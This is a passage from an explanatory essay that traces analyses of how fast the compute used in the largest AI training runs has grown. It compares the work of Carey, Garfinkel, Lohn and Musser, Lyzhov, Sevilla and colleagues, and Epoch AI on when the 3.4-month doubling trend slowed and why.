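The third milestone, simulating the whole evolution of nervous systems, would take at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days, which was far out of reach. Carey guessed that artificial general intelligence would need less compute than that, since human designers would supply most of the algorithm, but he could not say whether it would come before or after the 285-year milestone. As a simpler test, he suggested that anyone who thought the step from AlphaGo Zero to general intelligence was larger than the step from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero should expect the later step to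 take more than six years.

### Would AI progress slow with it?

Garfinkel, who was also at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in December 2018 that if compute was driving AI progress and the growth of compute had to end, progress should presumably slow as well. He thought people who learned about OpenAI's trend should lower two estimates. The first was how much each increase in compute had achieved, since the progress they had seen had taken much more compute than they realized. The second was how long the increases could go on, a point for which he cited Carey. He concluded that, unless something major changed, progress should slow fairly soon, and AI should by then have come less far than people expected.

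Garfinkel considered this more or less the default interpretation, because people usually read such data this way in other fields. Drug companies have spent exponentially more on research while the flow of new drugs has stayed steady. The industry calls this "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards) and treats it as a problem. Anyone who wanted to treat AI differently needed to give a clear reason.

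Garfinkel could see one possible reason, a threshold argument that builds on milestones like Carey's. Anyone making it would have to estimate how much compute a system needs to match the brain, show that the trend will reach that amount before it ends, and show that having the compute is nearly enough to train such a system quickly. Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make all three steps convincing. He also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the projects with the most compute. If AI progress depends more on what a typical talented researcher can use, we can infer little about it from the trend either way.

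A reply from March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, tries to defend roughly this threshold argument. It proposes treating capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. OpenAI had shown that compute was higher than people thought, so the estimate of either capability or algorithm quality had to change. Garfinkel in effect kept the capability estimate fixed and lowered the one for algorithms. The reply's author had first reacted by raising the capability estimate. Raising it is only possible if nobody knows very precisely how capable current systems are, and the author conceded that Garfinkel's approach was probably the right default.

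But the author denied that worse algorithms mean a longer wait for human-level AI, and thought it mattered more whether training runs would overtake the brain before the money ran out. Counting from AlphaGo Zero's release, the author estimated that companies could keep up the trend for about 2.5 years after March 2019, and perhaps less, since they might not want to cut other research to pay for AI.

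But the author thought Carey's brain estimates were too high. Most of them measured the computation needed to simulate a physical brain in detail, rather than the useful computation the brain does, which is what matters. Comparing brain regions with programs that do similar jobs, such as processing images, gives something closer to 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain does about 10^25 FLOP over a childhood, roughly a hundred times what AlphaGo Zero used. The trend would have reached a training run of that size in late 2019, at a cost of about $700 million, or $2 billion to $3 billion if one project had to pay for all the hardware. The author expected a run that large within five years even if growth slowed, and expected progress after that to depend on better algorithms.

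One commenter asked whether the author would accept Garfinkel's argument if there were a reliable measure of how far current systems are from human-level AI. The author said yes, as long as people had already known where AI stood on that measure, and how fast it was moving, before OpenAI published its data. So the author and Garfinkel disagree mainly about evidence. Someone who trusts the record of what AI systems can do should become more pessimistic on learning how much compute those abilities took. There is less reason for pessimism if that record is nearly unreadable and the distance to the brain is a better guide.

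Other commenters questioned the inputs. One argued that chipmakers would build more factories if AI companies were willing to pay, and that chips might get cheaper as production grew. The author agreed that Carey's price trends described general-purpose hardware and that AI chips would probably improve faster for a while. Another commenter objected to counting FLOP at all. A thousand computers running at one million FLOP/s each have ten times the total speed of a single computer running at 100 million, but on many problems the single computer finishes sooner because the thousand spend so much time exchanging data.

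### Lohn and Musser's trend line

Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated that last objection, along with ones about money and the supply of chips, in a January policy brief also called *AI and Compute*. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train.

Lohn and Musser did not set a single spending ceiling. They calculated what a run on the 3.4-month trend line would cost at successive dates and left it to the reader to judge when the amounts became absurd. They priced a petaflop/s-day at about $450, the cost of renting a Google TPU for 57 hours at its maximum advertised speed. At the end of 2021 the trend line stood at just over a million petaflop/s-days, or more than $450 million. If prices stayed the same, it would continue as follows:

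| Date | Cost of a run on the trend line | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | a year of the Apollo program, as a share of GDP |
| June 2026 | more than US GDP | |

The Apollo row seems to be wrong. Lohn and Musser put the program's annual cost at 2.2% of GDP, about four times the peak that Carey's figures give for all of NASA. But because the trend is so steep, a fourfold difference shifts the date when training would cost as much as Apollo by only seven months.

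They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as on the entire search for the Higgs boson, so they expected the trend to break "within two to three years at the latest," if it had not already.

The CSET brief uses deliberately low prices, which assume that chips run at full speed all the time. Its method puts the cost of GPT-3 at $1.65 million, though it gives $4.6 million as a more accurate figure. Carey's $10 million for AlphaGo Zero works out to about $5,400 per petaflop/s-day, twelve times the brief's price, partly because he included the earlier experiments. Even so, the brief's trend line passes his $200 billion ceiling around June 2024, at the end of the range of dates he published six years earlier.

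As in Carey's analysis, cheaper computation made little difference. At constant prices, training costs would pass US GDP in June 2026. If price-performance doubled every four years, that would happen in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. Even a doubling every year would not delay it beyond the end of the decade. Lohn and Musser thought the assumption of constant prices was roughly accurate. The rental prices of the main cloud GPUs had not fallen for several years, and Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, did only 5% more standard-precision operations per dollar than the V100 from 2017. Chips had improved mostly by working with less precise numbers, which let the newest ones train models two to three times as fast as in 2017. Lohn and Musser expected this gain to run out, because too little precision makes the models worse.

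Epoch AI objected to Lohn and Musser's figure for 2021. It was 70% confident that the most expensive training run that year had cost less than $45 million, a tenth of what the trend line implied. This is a fair point about actual spending, though Lohn and Musser themselves noted that the largest known models were below the line. Their end date applies to a developer on OpenAI's line. A developer that starts well below it could increase compute at the same rate for longer before reaching the same ceiling, by about eleven months for every factor of ten.

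### Running out of chips

The supply of chips also limits how much compute a developer can buy. Lohn and Musser estimated that supply from market data. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia made about 15% of them, equivalent to about 75 million a year. Data centers accounted for 37% of Nvidia's revenue. If they also bought 37% of its GPUs, that was about 28 million a year, and since Nvidia had 80% of the data center market, data centers bought about 35 million GPUs a year in total.

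This estimate is almost certainly too high, as Lohn and Musser acknowledged. Data center chips cost far more than gaming chips, so 37% of revenue corresponds to a much smaller share of units. Many of the chips are also better suited to inference than to training. But a high estimate makes the trend look sustainable for longer.

If chips last three years, data centers hold about 105 million of them at a time. Suppose each runs at 1.63 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a speed researchers had reached in training on A100s, and all of them spend three years training the same model. Together they would perform about 19 billion petaflop/s-days, a level the trend line reaches in December 2025. Ten times as many chips would delay that date by only a year.

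To finish on time, such a run would have had to start at the end of 2022 and use every data center accelerator made since 2019.

### Coordinating the chips

The third obstacle was getting so many chips to work together. Earlier systems mostly used data parallelism, which requires every chip to hold a full copy of the model. By 2021 the largest models no longer fit on one chip. Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, needed 280 GPUs for each copy. Its developers divided the layers among 35 servers, and each layer among the eight GPUs in a server. Several copies ran side by side on different data.

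The chips in such an arrangement constantly wait for each other's results, and the delays get worse as the model grows. Lohn and Musser thought that managing the traffic between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Some experts doubted that developers could spread transformers like GPT-3 over many more chips than they were already using. Lohn and Musser calculated when money and chip supply would limit growth, but they made no such estimate for this problem.

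The other two limits were still some way off for any model developers were likely to want. Using OpenAI's equations for how much compute a language model needs, Lohn and Musser estimated that a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters would cost about $200 million to train. One with 100 trillion parameters would cost over $2 billion, which a government could afford, and would occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year, or 0.2% of the accelerators they thought data centers bought annually. By these projections, compute could still grow a great deal, but not at the old rate.

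Lohn and Musser expected compute growth to slow rather than stop, and better algorithms to make up for only part of the slowdown. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers had cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 300,000. Lohn and Musser still advised policymakers to rely less on compute, because slower growth would make progress depend more on people who could improve algorithms and run models across many chips. They recommended that the United States train and attract more of these people instead of simply outspending its rivals. They also recommended that a planned national research resource provide training in these skills as well as computing time, and that developers of the largest models give vetted outside researchers access to those models.

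They also pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It had transformed part of biology, though training it took a few weeks on 16 TPUs and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### Was GPT-3 on the trend?

The brief contradicts itself on whether the slowdown had already begun. In the introduction, Lohn and Musser write that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3." A few pages later, they conclude from two cases that the trend may have started to slow. They report that the trend line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 was released, more than five times what GPT-3 used. They add that a one-trillion-parameter model, which Nvidia had estimated would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days to train, would have been a year behind the line if it had come out in October 2021.

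Their own numbers favor the second view. They say GPT-3 used about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is 19 doublings in 92 months, or one every 4.8 months.

The trend line in the CSET brief was also a lenient standard. Extending the 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days gives about a million petaflop/s-days by May 2020, when GPT-3 came out. The brief's line does not reach that level until the end of 2021. GPT-3 fell short of the brief's line by a factor of five or six, and of the extrapolation from AlphaGo Zero by a factor of nearly 300.

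## Two early readings of the slowdown: a stall, or two trends mixed into one

Nine months before Lohn and Musser's brief, Alex Lyzhov argued in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. In February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues proposed instead that OpenAI had drawn one line through both ordinary research systems and a few very expensive company projects, though the two groups' training compute grew at different rates.

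If Lyzhov was right, compute growth in the largest training runs had almost stopped long before anyone came near Carey's spending ceilings. On the other reading, that two trends had been mixed into one, most of the field had never slowed down.

### Less than one doubling in three years

Lyzhov took OpenAI's chart, added his own estimates for several large models released since, and looked for runs that had used more compute than those models, but found none. By his count, the compute used in the largest run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, and less than once between 2018 and 2021.

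The largest run he knew of was still GPT-3, whose developers had published the details. Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the total is

174.6 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 × 6 ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. This leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, because it usually accounts for less than 10% of the compute. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions on the same amount of text, but all seven together took only about a seventh as much compute as the large one.

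AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860 petaflop/s-days in October 2017. GPT-3 used 1.96 times as much, just short of one doubling in 31 months. Sevilla and colleagues give Lyzhov's ratio as 1.5. This fits his comments, in which he estimates AlphaGo Zero's compute at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10^23. Depending on the ratio, the doubling time from one record to the next was 32 to 53 months.

Lyzhov estimated that a run would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute to return to the trend line. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million, and chips had not improved much since, so he estimated that such a run would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. One commenter asked whether anyone had yet earned back even what GPT-3 cost. Lyzhov also cited a remark by the writer Gwern Branwen that disruptions in supply and demand were partly to blame, in which case the slowdown might be temporary.

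Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs did pick up again. Google's PaLM came out about a year after Lyzhov's post, and Epoch AI lists its training compute at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times that of GPT-3.

### Estimates for AlphaStar

Lyzhov's claim that nobody had trained a system with more compute than GPT-3 depended on estimates for systems whose developers had not published a total. The most disputed estimate was for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. A forum user had earlier put it at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about fifteen times the figure for AlphaGo Zero, and concluded that the trend was continuing. AlphaStar would have used more compute than GPT-3 if that estimate was right.

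Lyzhov calculated

12 agents × 44 days × 86,400 seconds × 32 boards × 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

An agent here is one of the competing players DeepMind trained against each other, and a board holds several of Google's TPU chips. The 0.33 is the utilization OpenAI usually assumed.

The older estimate assumed 600 agents training for 14 days on 16 TPUs each. It was based on DeepMind's first announcement, which said the league of agents ran for 14 days "using 16 TPUs for each agent." The forum user halved the total because agents joined the league gradually, but he did not adjust for utilization.

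Lyzhov thought the forum user had misread the sentence. New agents branched off from old ones, and the old ones seemed to stay in the league only as fixed opponents. If so, DeepMind trained the 600 agents one after another over a total of 14 days. At Lyzhov's utilization, the whole league would have taken about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about 900 times less than the forum user's figure.

For his own estimate, Lyzhov used DeepMind's later paper in *Nature*, which describes a bigger experiment more clearly. DeepMind trained twelve agents, each on 32 TPUs for 44 days. A later commenter, Robi Rahman, pointed out that Lyzhov's estimate had a mistake too. The 32 TPUs were single chips, but Lyzhov had given each one the speed of a whole four-chip board. Rahman's corrected figure is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a little over a third of the figure for AlphaGo Zero.

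The estimates range from 6 × 10^22 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 40, or 18 months of growth at the 3.4-month doubling rate. Only the highest estimate would have fit the trend.

Some of the other estimates were no more certain. Lyzhov had no training figures for iGPT-XL, OpenAI's largest image model, so he multiplied his estimate for the next size down by five, the ratio of training compute between two GPT-3 models of the same sizes.

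Lyzhov's figures for GShard, a Google translation model, contain an arithmetic error. For the dense version, which uses all of its parameters on every token, his numbers multiply to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but he gives the result as 2.6 × 10^22. With the correct figure, GShard would have used more compute than AlphaGo Zero and almost as much as GPT-3. It still would not have set a record, so his main claim holds.

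### How far below the line was GPT-3?

Lyzhov, Lohn and Musser and a simple extrapolation from AlphaGo Zero all use a doubling time of 3.4 months, but they put GPT-3 at very different distances below the line. They disagree because each line starts at a different height. The table shows where four such lines stood when AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 came out, in petaflop/s-days:

| Line | October 2017 | May 2020 | May 2020 value compared with GPT-3 |
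|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser | 36 | 20,000 | 5.5x |
| Lyzhov | about 80 | about 45,000 | 12x |
| Fitted to 12 of OpenAI's 15 systems | about 150 | about 115,000 | 32x |
| Starting from AlphaGo Zero | 1,860 | about 1,030,000 | 280x |

Lohn and Musser published the figure of 20,000. Lyzhov's row is calculated backward from his factor of 100 in April 2021. The last two rows are new calculations. One is a least-squares fit to AlphaGo Zero and the eleven systems for which OpenAI showed its calculations, which gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. The other is the extrapolation from AlphaGo Zero already mentioned.

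A fitted line runs through the middle of the data, but AlphaGo Zero was far above it, using about 12 times as much compute as the line gives for its date and about 50 times as much as Lohn and Musser's line gives. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero means assuming that every later record will be just as exceptional.

The choice also changes how far behind the trend GPT-3 was. Lohn and Musser's line reaches GPT-3's training compute in September 2019, about eight months before the model came out, while the line from AlphaGo Zero reaches it in early 2018.

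A fitted line is the fairer test of whether the trend continued, and by that test the evidence of a slowdown was still fairly weak in May 2020. GPT-3 was below Lohn and Musser's line by a factor of 5.5, but AlphaGo Zero had been above it by a much larger factor, so ordinary scatter could easily explain the gap. But no larger model appeared over the next ten months, while the line kept rising. By the time Lyzhov wrote, even this lowest line was at more than 40 times GPT-3's compute, a gap that is hard to explain by scatter.

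Lyzhov's two headline numbers use different baselines. He gets the factor of 100 by comparing GPT-3 with a trend line, and "less than one doubling" by comparing GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero. The second comparison makes growth look slower because AlphaGo Zero is an unusually high starting point.

### A larger sample and two classes of model

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, about eight times as many as OpenAI had. Each system had to learn from data, have reported experimental results, improve on earlier work and be notable. The team judged notability subjectively for systems from 2020 onward because these had had little time to collect citations.

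They estimated compute with OpenAI's two methods. In their summary of the paper, they say they often assumed a GPU utilization of 10%, while OpenAI usually assumed 33%. If they did this equally often for old and new systems, the lower assumption shifts the whole trend down without changing its slope.

They found that training compute had doubled every five to six months since about 2010. They also saw a group of much larger models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015. Large companies had trained them, presumably with budgets that other developers did not have. The paper is inconsistent about how much more compute these models used than the rest, giving 10 to 100 times in the abstract and 100 to 1,000 times in the conclusion. In its main results, compute doubled about every 10 months for these large-scale models and every 5.7 months for the others, which the paper calls regular-scale.

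To find out why OpenAI's figure was so much faster, they divided their own data at December 2017, when DeepMind presented AlphaZero, the last system on OpenAI's chart. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95% ranges in parentheses:

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |
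| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) | 10.7 (7.8–27.2) |

(The large-scale series starts in September 2015.)

For the years OpenAI studied, Sevilla and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 systems, close to OpenAI's 3.4 months from 15. OpenAI's estimate therefore seems accurate for that period and little affected by its choice of systems. The two analyses diverge only when later years are included.

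In the table, compute for all models doubled every 3.7 months in the first period and every 4.5 in the second, but every 5.7 over the whole time. The overall doubling time can be longer than both because the trend lines for the two periods don't meet. The first line reaches about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. For the large-scale models the drop is thirtyfold, from 3 × 10^23 to 10^22. The first period ended with some exceptionally large systems, and the models that followed were mostly much smaller.

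### Why they preferred two trends

Sevilla and colleagues proposed two interpretations of these numbers. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, with the doubling time rising from about four months to about five. Or large-scale models may have split off from the main trend in late 2015, while regular-scale models kept growing at much the same rate, doubling every 4.5 months until the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after that. In that case, OpenAI's line was steep because its early points were regular-scale models and its last ones were large-scale models.

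They favored two trends for two reasons. The first was that two trends seemed to predict developments after 2017 better, whereas Lyzhov had found that a single trend did not extend past that year. But Lyzhov's result only counts against a single trend that continues at the same rate. It is consistent with a single trend that slows down, which was the alternative they were considering.

Their other reason was that companies had begun spending far more on some projects than earlier trends suggested. The great deal of publicity DeepMind got from AlphaGo and AlphaStar might have justified the expense, and OpenAI could hope to earn back GPT-3's cost by selling access to it. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These estimates support the idea that spending jumped around 2016 or 2017, though the AlphaGo Zero figure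 is probably too high. They are not evidence that spending then kept growing along a new trend, since each system listed cost less than the one before. The paper says that without inside knowledge it is hard to tell whether these projects were a different category or a continuation of the old trend.

### Is large-scale a real category?

Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by looking at the chart, then looked for a numerical rule that would give roughly the same selection. For each model, they calculated how many standard deviations its log compute lay above the average for models published within two years of it. They called a model from 2016 or later large-scale if this number, its Z-value, was at least 0.76.

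Such a rule finds a top group in any scattered data. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 22% of values are more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. Sevilla and colleagues found 20 of 83 models above that threshold, or 24%. A single trend with ordinary scatter would have produced a group of about the same size, so the size of the group can't show whether its models are a distinct kind.

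The levels of the trend lines give some better evidence for a split. The line for 2010 to 2016 ends at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the line for regular-scale models starts in 2016 at the same level. If the large-scale models are included, the later line starts about three times higher. One would expect this pattern if a new group of models had appeared above an unchanged trend. But a factor of three is small compared with the scatter. In Epoch AI's current table, two models from December 2014 differ in compute by a factor of nearly 500,000. The large-scale models were also chosen by eye, and may have been chosen partly so that the remaining models made a smooth line.

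The paper also tests lower thresholds. With a cutoff of 0.54, the class grows from 20 models to 32, and its doubling time rises only from 10.3 months to 11.6. This shows that the larger models in the sample grew relatively slowly after 2016 wherever one draws the boundary, but not that a real boundary separates them from the other models.

The early part of the large-scale trend is much less certain. Its doubling time of 3.0 months is based on seven models spanning 27 months. They lie very close to the trend line, but seven points can do that by chance. Several are also versions of one DeepMind project, so they are not independent evidence of what companies in general were doing.

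The paper's table also seems to contain a misprint for this fit, which it lists as rising from 2 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Nine doublings are only a 512-fold increase, so the line must start near 6 × 10^20. That is fairly close to Epoch AI's current figure of 3.8 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Fan, the first version of AlphaGo. Epoch AI now estimates 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaZero, less than for AlphaGo Fan two years earlier. With that figure, AlphaZero would probably not count as large-scale, and the steep early trend would lose its last data point.

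The authors acknowledged most of these problems. They wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models," and listed thirteen systems that could reasonably go in either group. They thought the slower growth of the large-scale models might be noise, but also suggested possible causes, including limited budgets and a shortage of chips. In their summary, they call the three eras one of the paper's "more speculative contributions."

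The large-scale trend was also a poor forecast. Starting from 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022, a 10-month doubling time gives about 2 × 10^24 by March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, used roughly ten times as much. Some of this gap is expected, because the trend describes an average large model and GPT-4 was the largest of its time. In *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024), Epoch AI replaced the large-scale category with the top-ten rule, saying it had set the old threshold to match its intuition about what counted as a frontier model.

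### The AlphaGo systems again

When a comparison of the 2022 analysis with OpenAI's appeared online, a reader objected that the large-scale trend depended heavily on two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The reader thought DeepMind had simply been willing to use far more compute on AlphaGo than anyone had used on any other model. In the 2022 data, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model when it appeared in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master that October, and no model passed it until August 2021. The two systems made growth look faster in the 2018 analysis, where they came late in the series, and slower in the 2022 analysis, where they came early in the large-scale era.

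In this data set, GPT-3 did not use more training compute than AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's figures put it at nearly twice AlphaGo Zero, and Lyzhov's at one and a half times. These differences are within the usual error of such estimates, and by any of them the record for training compute rose little in two and a half years.

One of the authors partly agreed with the reader and was sympathetic to the view that the two systems were off the trend. The author replied that leaving them out hardly changed the central estimate of the slope for the large models but removed a lot of noise.

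Excluding the two AlphaGo systems makes more difference for record models. Sevilla and colleagues found that record compute doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016. For the years after that, with both AlphaGo systems included, the doubling time is one year in the paper's text but 8.5 months in its table. Without them it is 7.5 months, and the trend line fits the data much better. On this last calculation, records grew about as fast after 2016 as before, and the AlphaGo systems were two very large outliers rather than evidence of a stall or a second trend.

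Games may be a special case, and the last three systems on OpenAI's chart all played games. The paper finds fairly steady compute growth for vision and language models, but no consistent trend among its 13 game-playing systems, whose range of possible growth rates includes a decline.

A slowdown still appears in OpenAI's own numbers if we leave out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, though this is only a rough check. The largest remaining system on the chart is Google's translation system from September 2016, at about 79 petaflop/s-days. It used 14,600 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, or one doubling every 3.5 months. GPT-3, 44 months later, used 46 times as much as the translation system, or one doubling every 8 months.

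Allowing for the factor-of-three uncertainty in the estimate for the translation system, the doubling time was 3.1 to 3.9 months before September 2016 and 6 to 11 months after it. So on OpenAI's figures, growth slowed considerably even without the AlphaGo systems. Sevilla and colleagues do not find this slowdown in their record models, mainly because they estimate much slower growth in the earlier period. That estimate is uncertain. It comes from seven models, starts in 2009 instead of 2012, and gives a 95% range of 3.1 to 11.9 months for the doubling time.

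## When growth slowed, and how fast it has been since

Without the AlphaGo systems, OpenAI's figures suggest that growth slowed some time after September 2016, but that comparison uses only three models. Two later studies ran formal tests on larger samples and found a slowdown, most likely around 2018, though neither could determine the year. Since then, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about four- to fivefold a year. The record for compute in a single run may have risen more slowly since mid-2025.

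### Testing for a bend

A bent line always fits a set of points at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more numbers to adjust, the date of the bend and the slope after it. Statisticians therefore compare the two using scores that add a penalty for each extra number, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which lower is better.

In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) compared how well a straight line and a bent line fit the models in Epoch AI's database that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. The bent line, which showed growth slowing after about 2017, scored 32 points better, and Lohn treats a difference of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence. By a related criterion, he put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million.

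The odds are less precise than they look because the calculation treats every model as independent evidence, and several of the largest models of 2015 to 2017 were versions of one DeepMind project. Still, a single constant growth rate clearly fits these models badly.

The date of the slowdown is much less certain, partly because under the 10% rule one huge run raises the threshold for every later model. AlphaGo Zero used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP by OpenAI's count, so from October 2017 a model needed 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to qualify. In Epoch AI's current table, the first later model to reach that level is Nvidia's Megatron-BERT, in September 2019. The rule therefore excludes nearly two years of models from around the time growth seems to have slowed.

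### The ten largest models

Epoch AI's 2024 study avoids this problem by following the ten largest models at any given time. It compares a straight line with a bent line and with a line that has a jump, where both the level and the slope can change. The bent line beat the straight one in all 1,000 resamplings of the data. The line with a jump also won every time, for each cutoff from the top five to the top twenty models.

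The table gives the study's four main results, with the uncertainty ranges in parentheses. The doubling times are converted from the growth rates.

| Fit | AlphaGo Master and Zero | Break | Growth after the break | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent line | left out | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) | 4.2x a year (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Bent line | kept | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 to Jan 2018) | 3.3x a year (2.8–4.1) | 6.9 months |
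| Line with a jump | left out | Aug 2018 (Sept 2014 to June 2020) | 4.8x a year (3.8–6.0) | 5.3 months |
| Line with a jump | kept | June 2018 (Dec 2016 to Apr 2019) | 4.4x a year (3.7–5.3) | 5.7 months |

Epoch AI prefers the first row and puts recent frontier growth at about 4x a year, but warns that the figure depends on choices like these.

The slowdown was specific to the frontier. For notable models of all sizes, the study found no reliable evidence of a break in the trend. A bent line fitted to them shows growth speeding up in December 2018, but a straight line fit better in most resamplings. This supports part of what Sevilla and colleagues had suggested, that most of the field never slowed down.

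### What the AlphaGo systems do to the fit

The two halves of a bent trend line have to meet. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero date from 2017, close to the bend, and by the older estimates they used far more compute than anything else at the time. Including them raises the point where the halves meet, which makes the early half steeper and the later half, which runs to the models of 2024, less steep.

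From January 2018 to May 2024, growth of 4.2x a year multiplies compute by about four times as much as growth of 3.3x a year. So if both lines end at the same height, keeping the AlphaGo systems raises the joint about fourfold.

In a line with a jump, the two halves don't have to meet, so the high points of 2017 can steepen the early half without flattening the later one. Epoch AI writes that the bent line fits best when the AlphaGo systems are included, but the line with a jump scores better in its own results, 195 to 201, and Epoch AI also favors it in a footnote. On that fit, growth after the break is 4.4x a year, slightly faster than in the study's preferred result. The bent line's 3.3x figure therefore seems to come mostly from forcing the two halves to meet.

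Epoch AI dropped the two systems because it considered them unusual examples of modern machine learning. They learned by playing games against themselves, and most of their training compute went into simulating those games to produce data. A language model like GPT-3 instead learned from text that people had already written.

This reason has become weaker since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers now run their models in practice environments as a crucial part of training, which takes a lot of compute. If generating data by trial and error makes a system untypical, the newest language models are becoming untypical too. The rule also seems inconsistent. Epoch AI lists only the two AlphaGo systems as excluded, so it presumably kept AlphaStar and OpenAI's Dota 2 player, OpenAI Five, which also learned by playing games.

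A study of what developers can afford also has reason to keep both systems, since DeepMind did pay for them.

### A different count for AlphaGo Zero

More recently, the compute estimates have changed. Epoch AI's current table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/250 of OpenAI's figure, and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

The new figure apparently leaves out the compute used for the self-play games that produced the training data. DeepMind updated AlphaGo Zero's network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 board positions. At roughly 10^11 FLOP per position, the updates come to 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, the number in the table. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database, describes the compute figures as reported by developers or "calculated via GPU-hours or backpropagation gradient updates." A count of gradient updates, the steps that adjust the network, excludes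 self-play.

If training compute means all the operations needed to train a model, OpenAI's count is the better one, because AlphaGo Zero could not have learned anything without the games. The new count reduces the increase in OpenAI's main comparison, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, from 300,000-fold to about 1,400-fold, or one doubling every 5.8 months. It also means that AlphaGo Zero used a tenth as much compute as Google's translation system of the year before.

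The slowdown still appears after the change, but it looks different. In the current table, the translation system sets the record in September 2016 with 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. An image model raises it to 8.7 × 10^21 in May 2018, and no model exceeds that until September 2019. The record therefore rises by about a third in three years, then about 35-fold over the next eight months, to GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23.

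This flat stretch almost exactly matches Epoch AI's range for the break, October 2016 to August 2019. When growth stops for three years and then recovers much of the shortfall at once, a trend line with a single bend can bend almost anywhere in the gap with little effect on the fit. "Around 2018" is a fair summary of the evidence, but it is the middle of a range nearly three years wide. Amodei and Hernandez published their trend in May 2018, so it could have ended anywhere from a year and a half before that to a little over a year after.

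### Language models slowed later

Epoch AI finds that growth in training compute also slowed for the ten largest language models at any time, in about June 2020 (range April 2019 to December 2021). After that, compute grew 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x). A single trend fitted to the whole period from June 2017 to May 2024 gives 10x a year.

OpenAI's GPT series shows why. GPT-1 came out in June 2018 with 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, about 480 times less than the largest image model of the previous month. Two years later GPT-3 held the record. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and release dates:

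| Step | Increase in compute | Time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 106x | 8 months | 1.3 months |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 163x | 15 months | 2.1 months |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68x | 34 months | 5.5 months |

Lohn used the same GPT series as evidence of slowing growth. The gaps between releases had doubled each time, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and OpenAI said in mid-2023 that it was not yet training GPT-5. But compute grew so fast over the first two steps because OpenAI was still catching up with the frontier. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, it grew at about the same pace as the frontier as a whole, so the slowdown in the series after 2020 is not evidence of a second slowdown at the frontier.

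Training compute for individual companies' largest models also grew at close to the general rate. Epoch AI estimates growth of 5.3x a year for OpenAI since 2017, 4.9x for Google DeepMind since 2012 and 7.1x for Meta since 2015. All three estimates are uncertain, and the range for OpenAI is 2.5x to 10.2x.

### Where "six months" comes from

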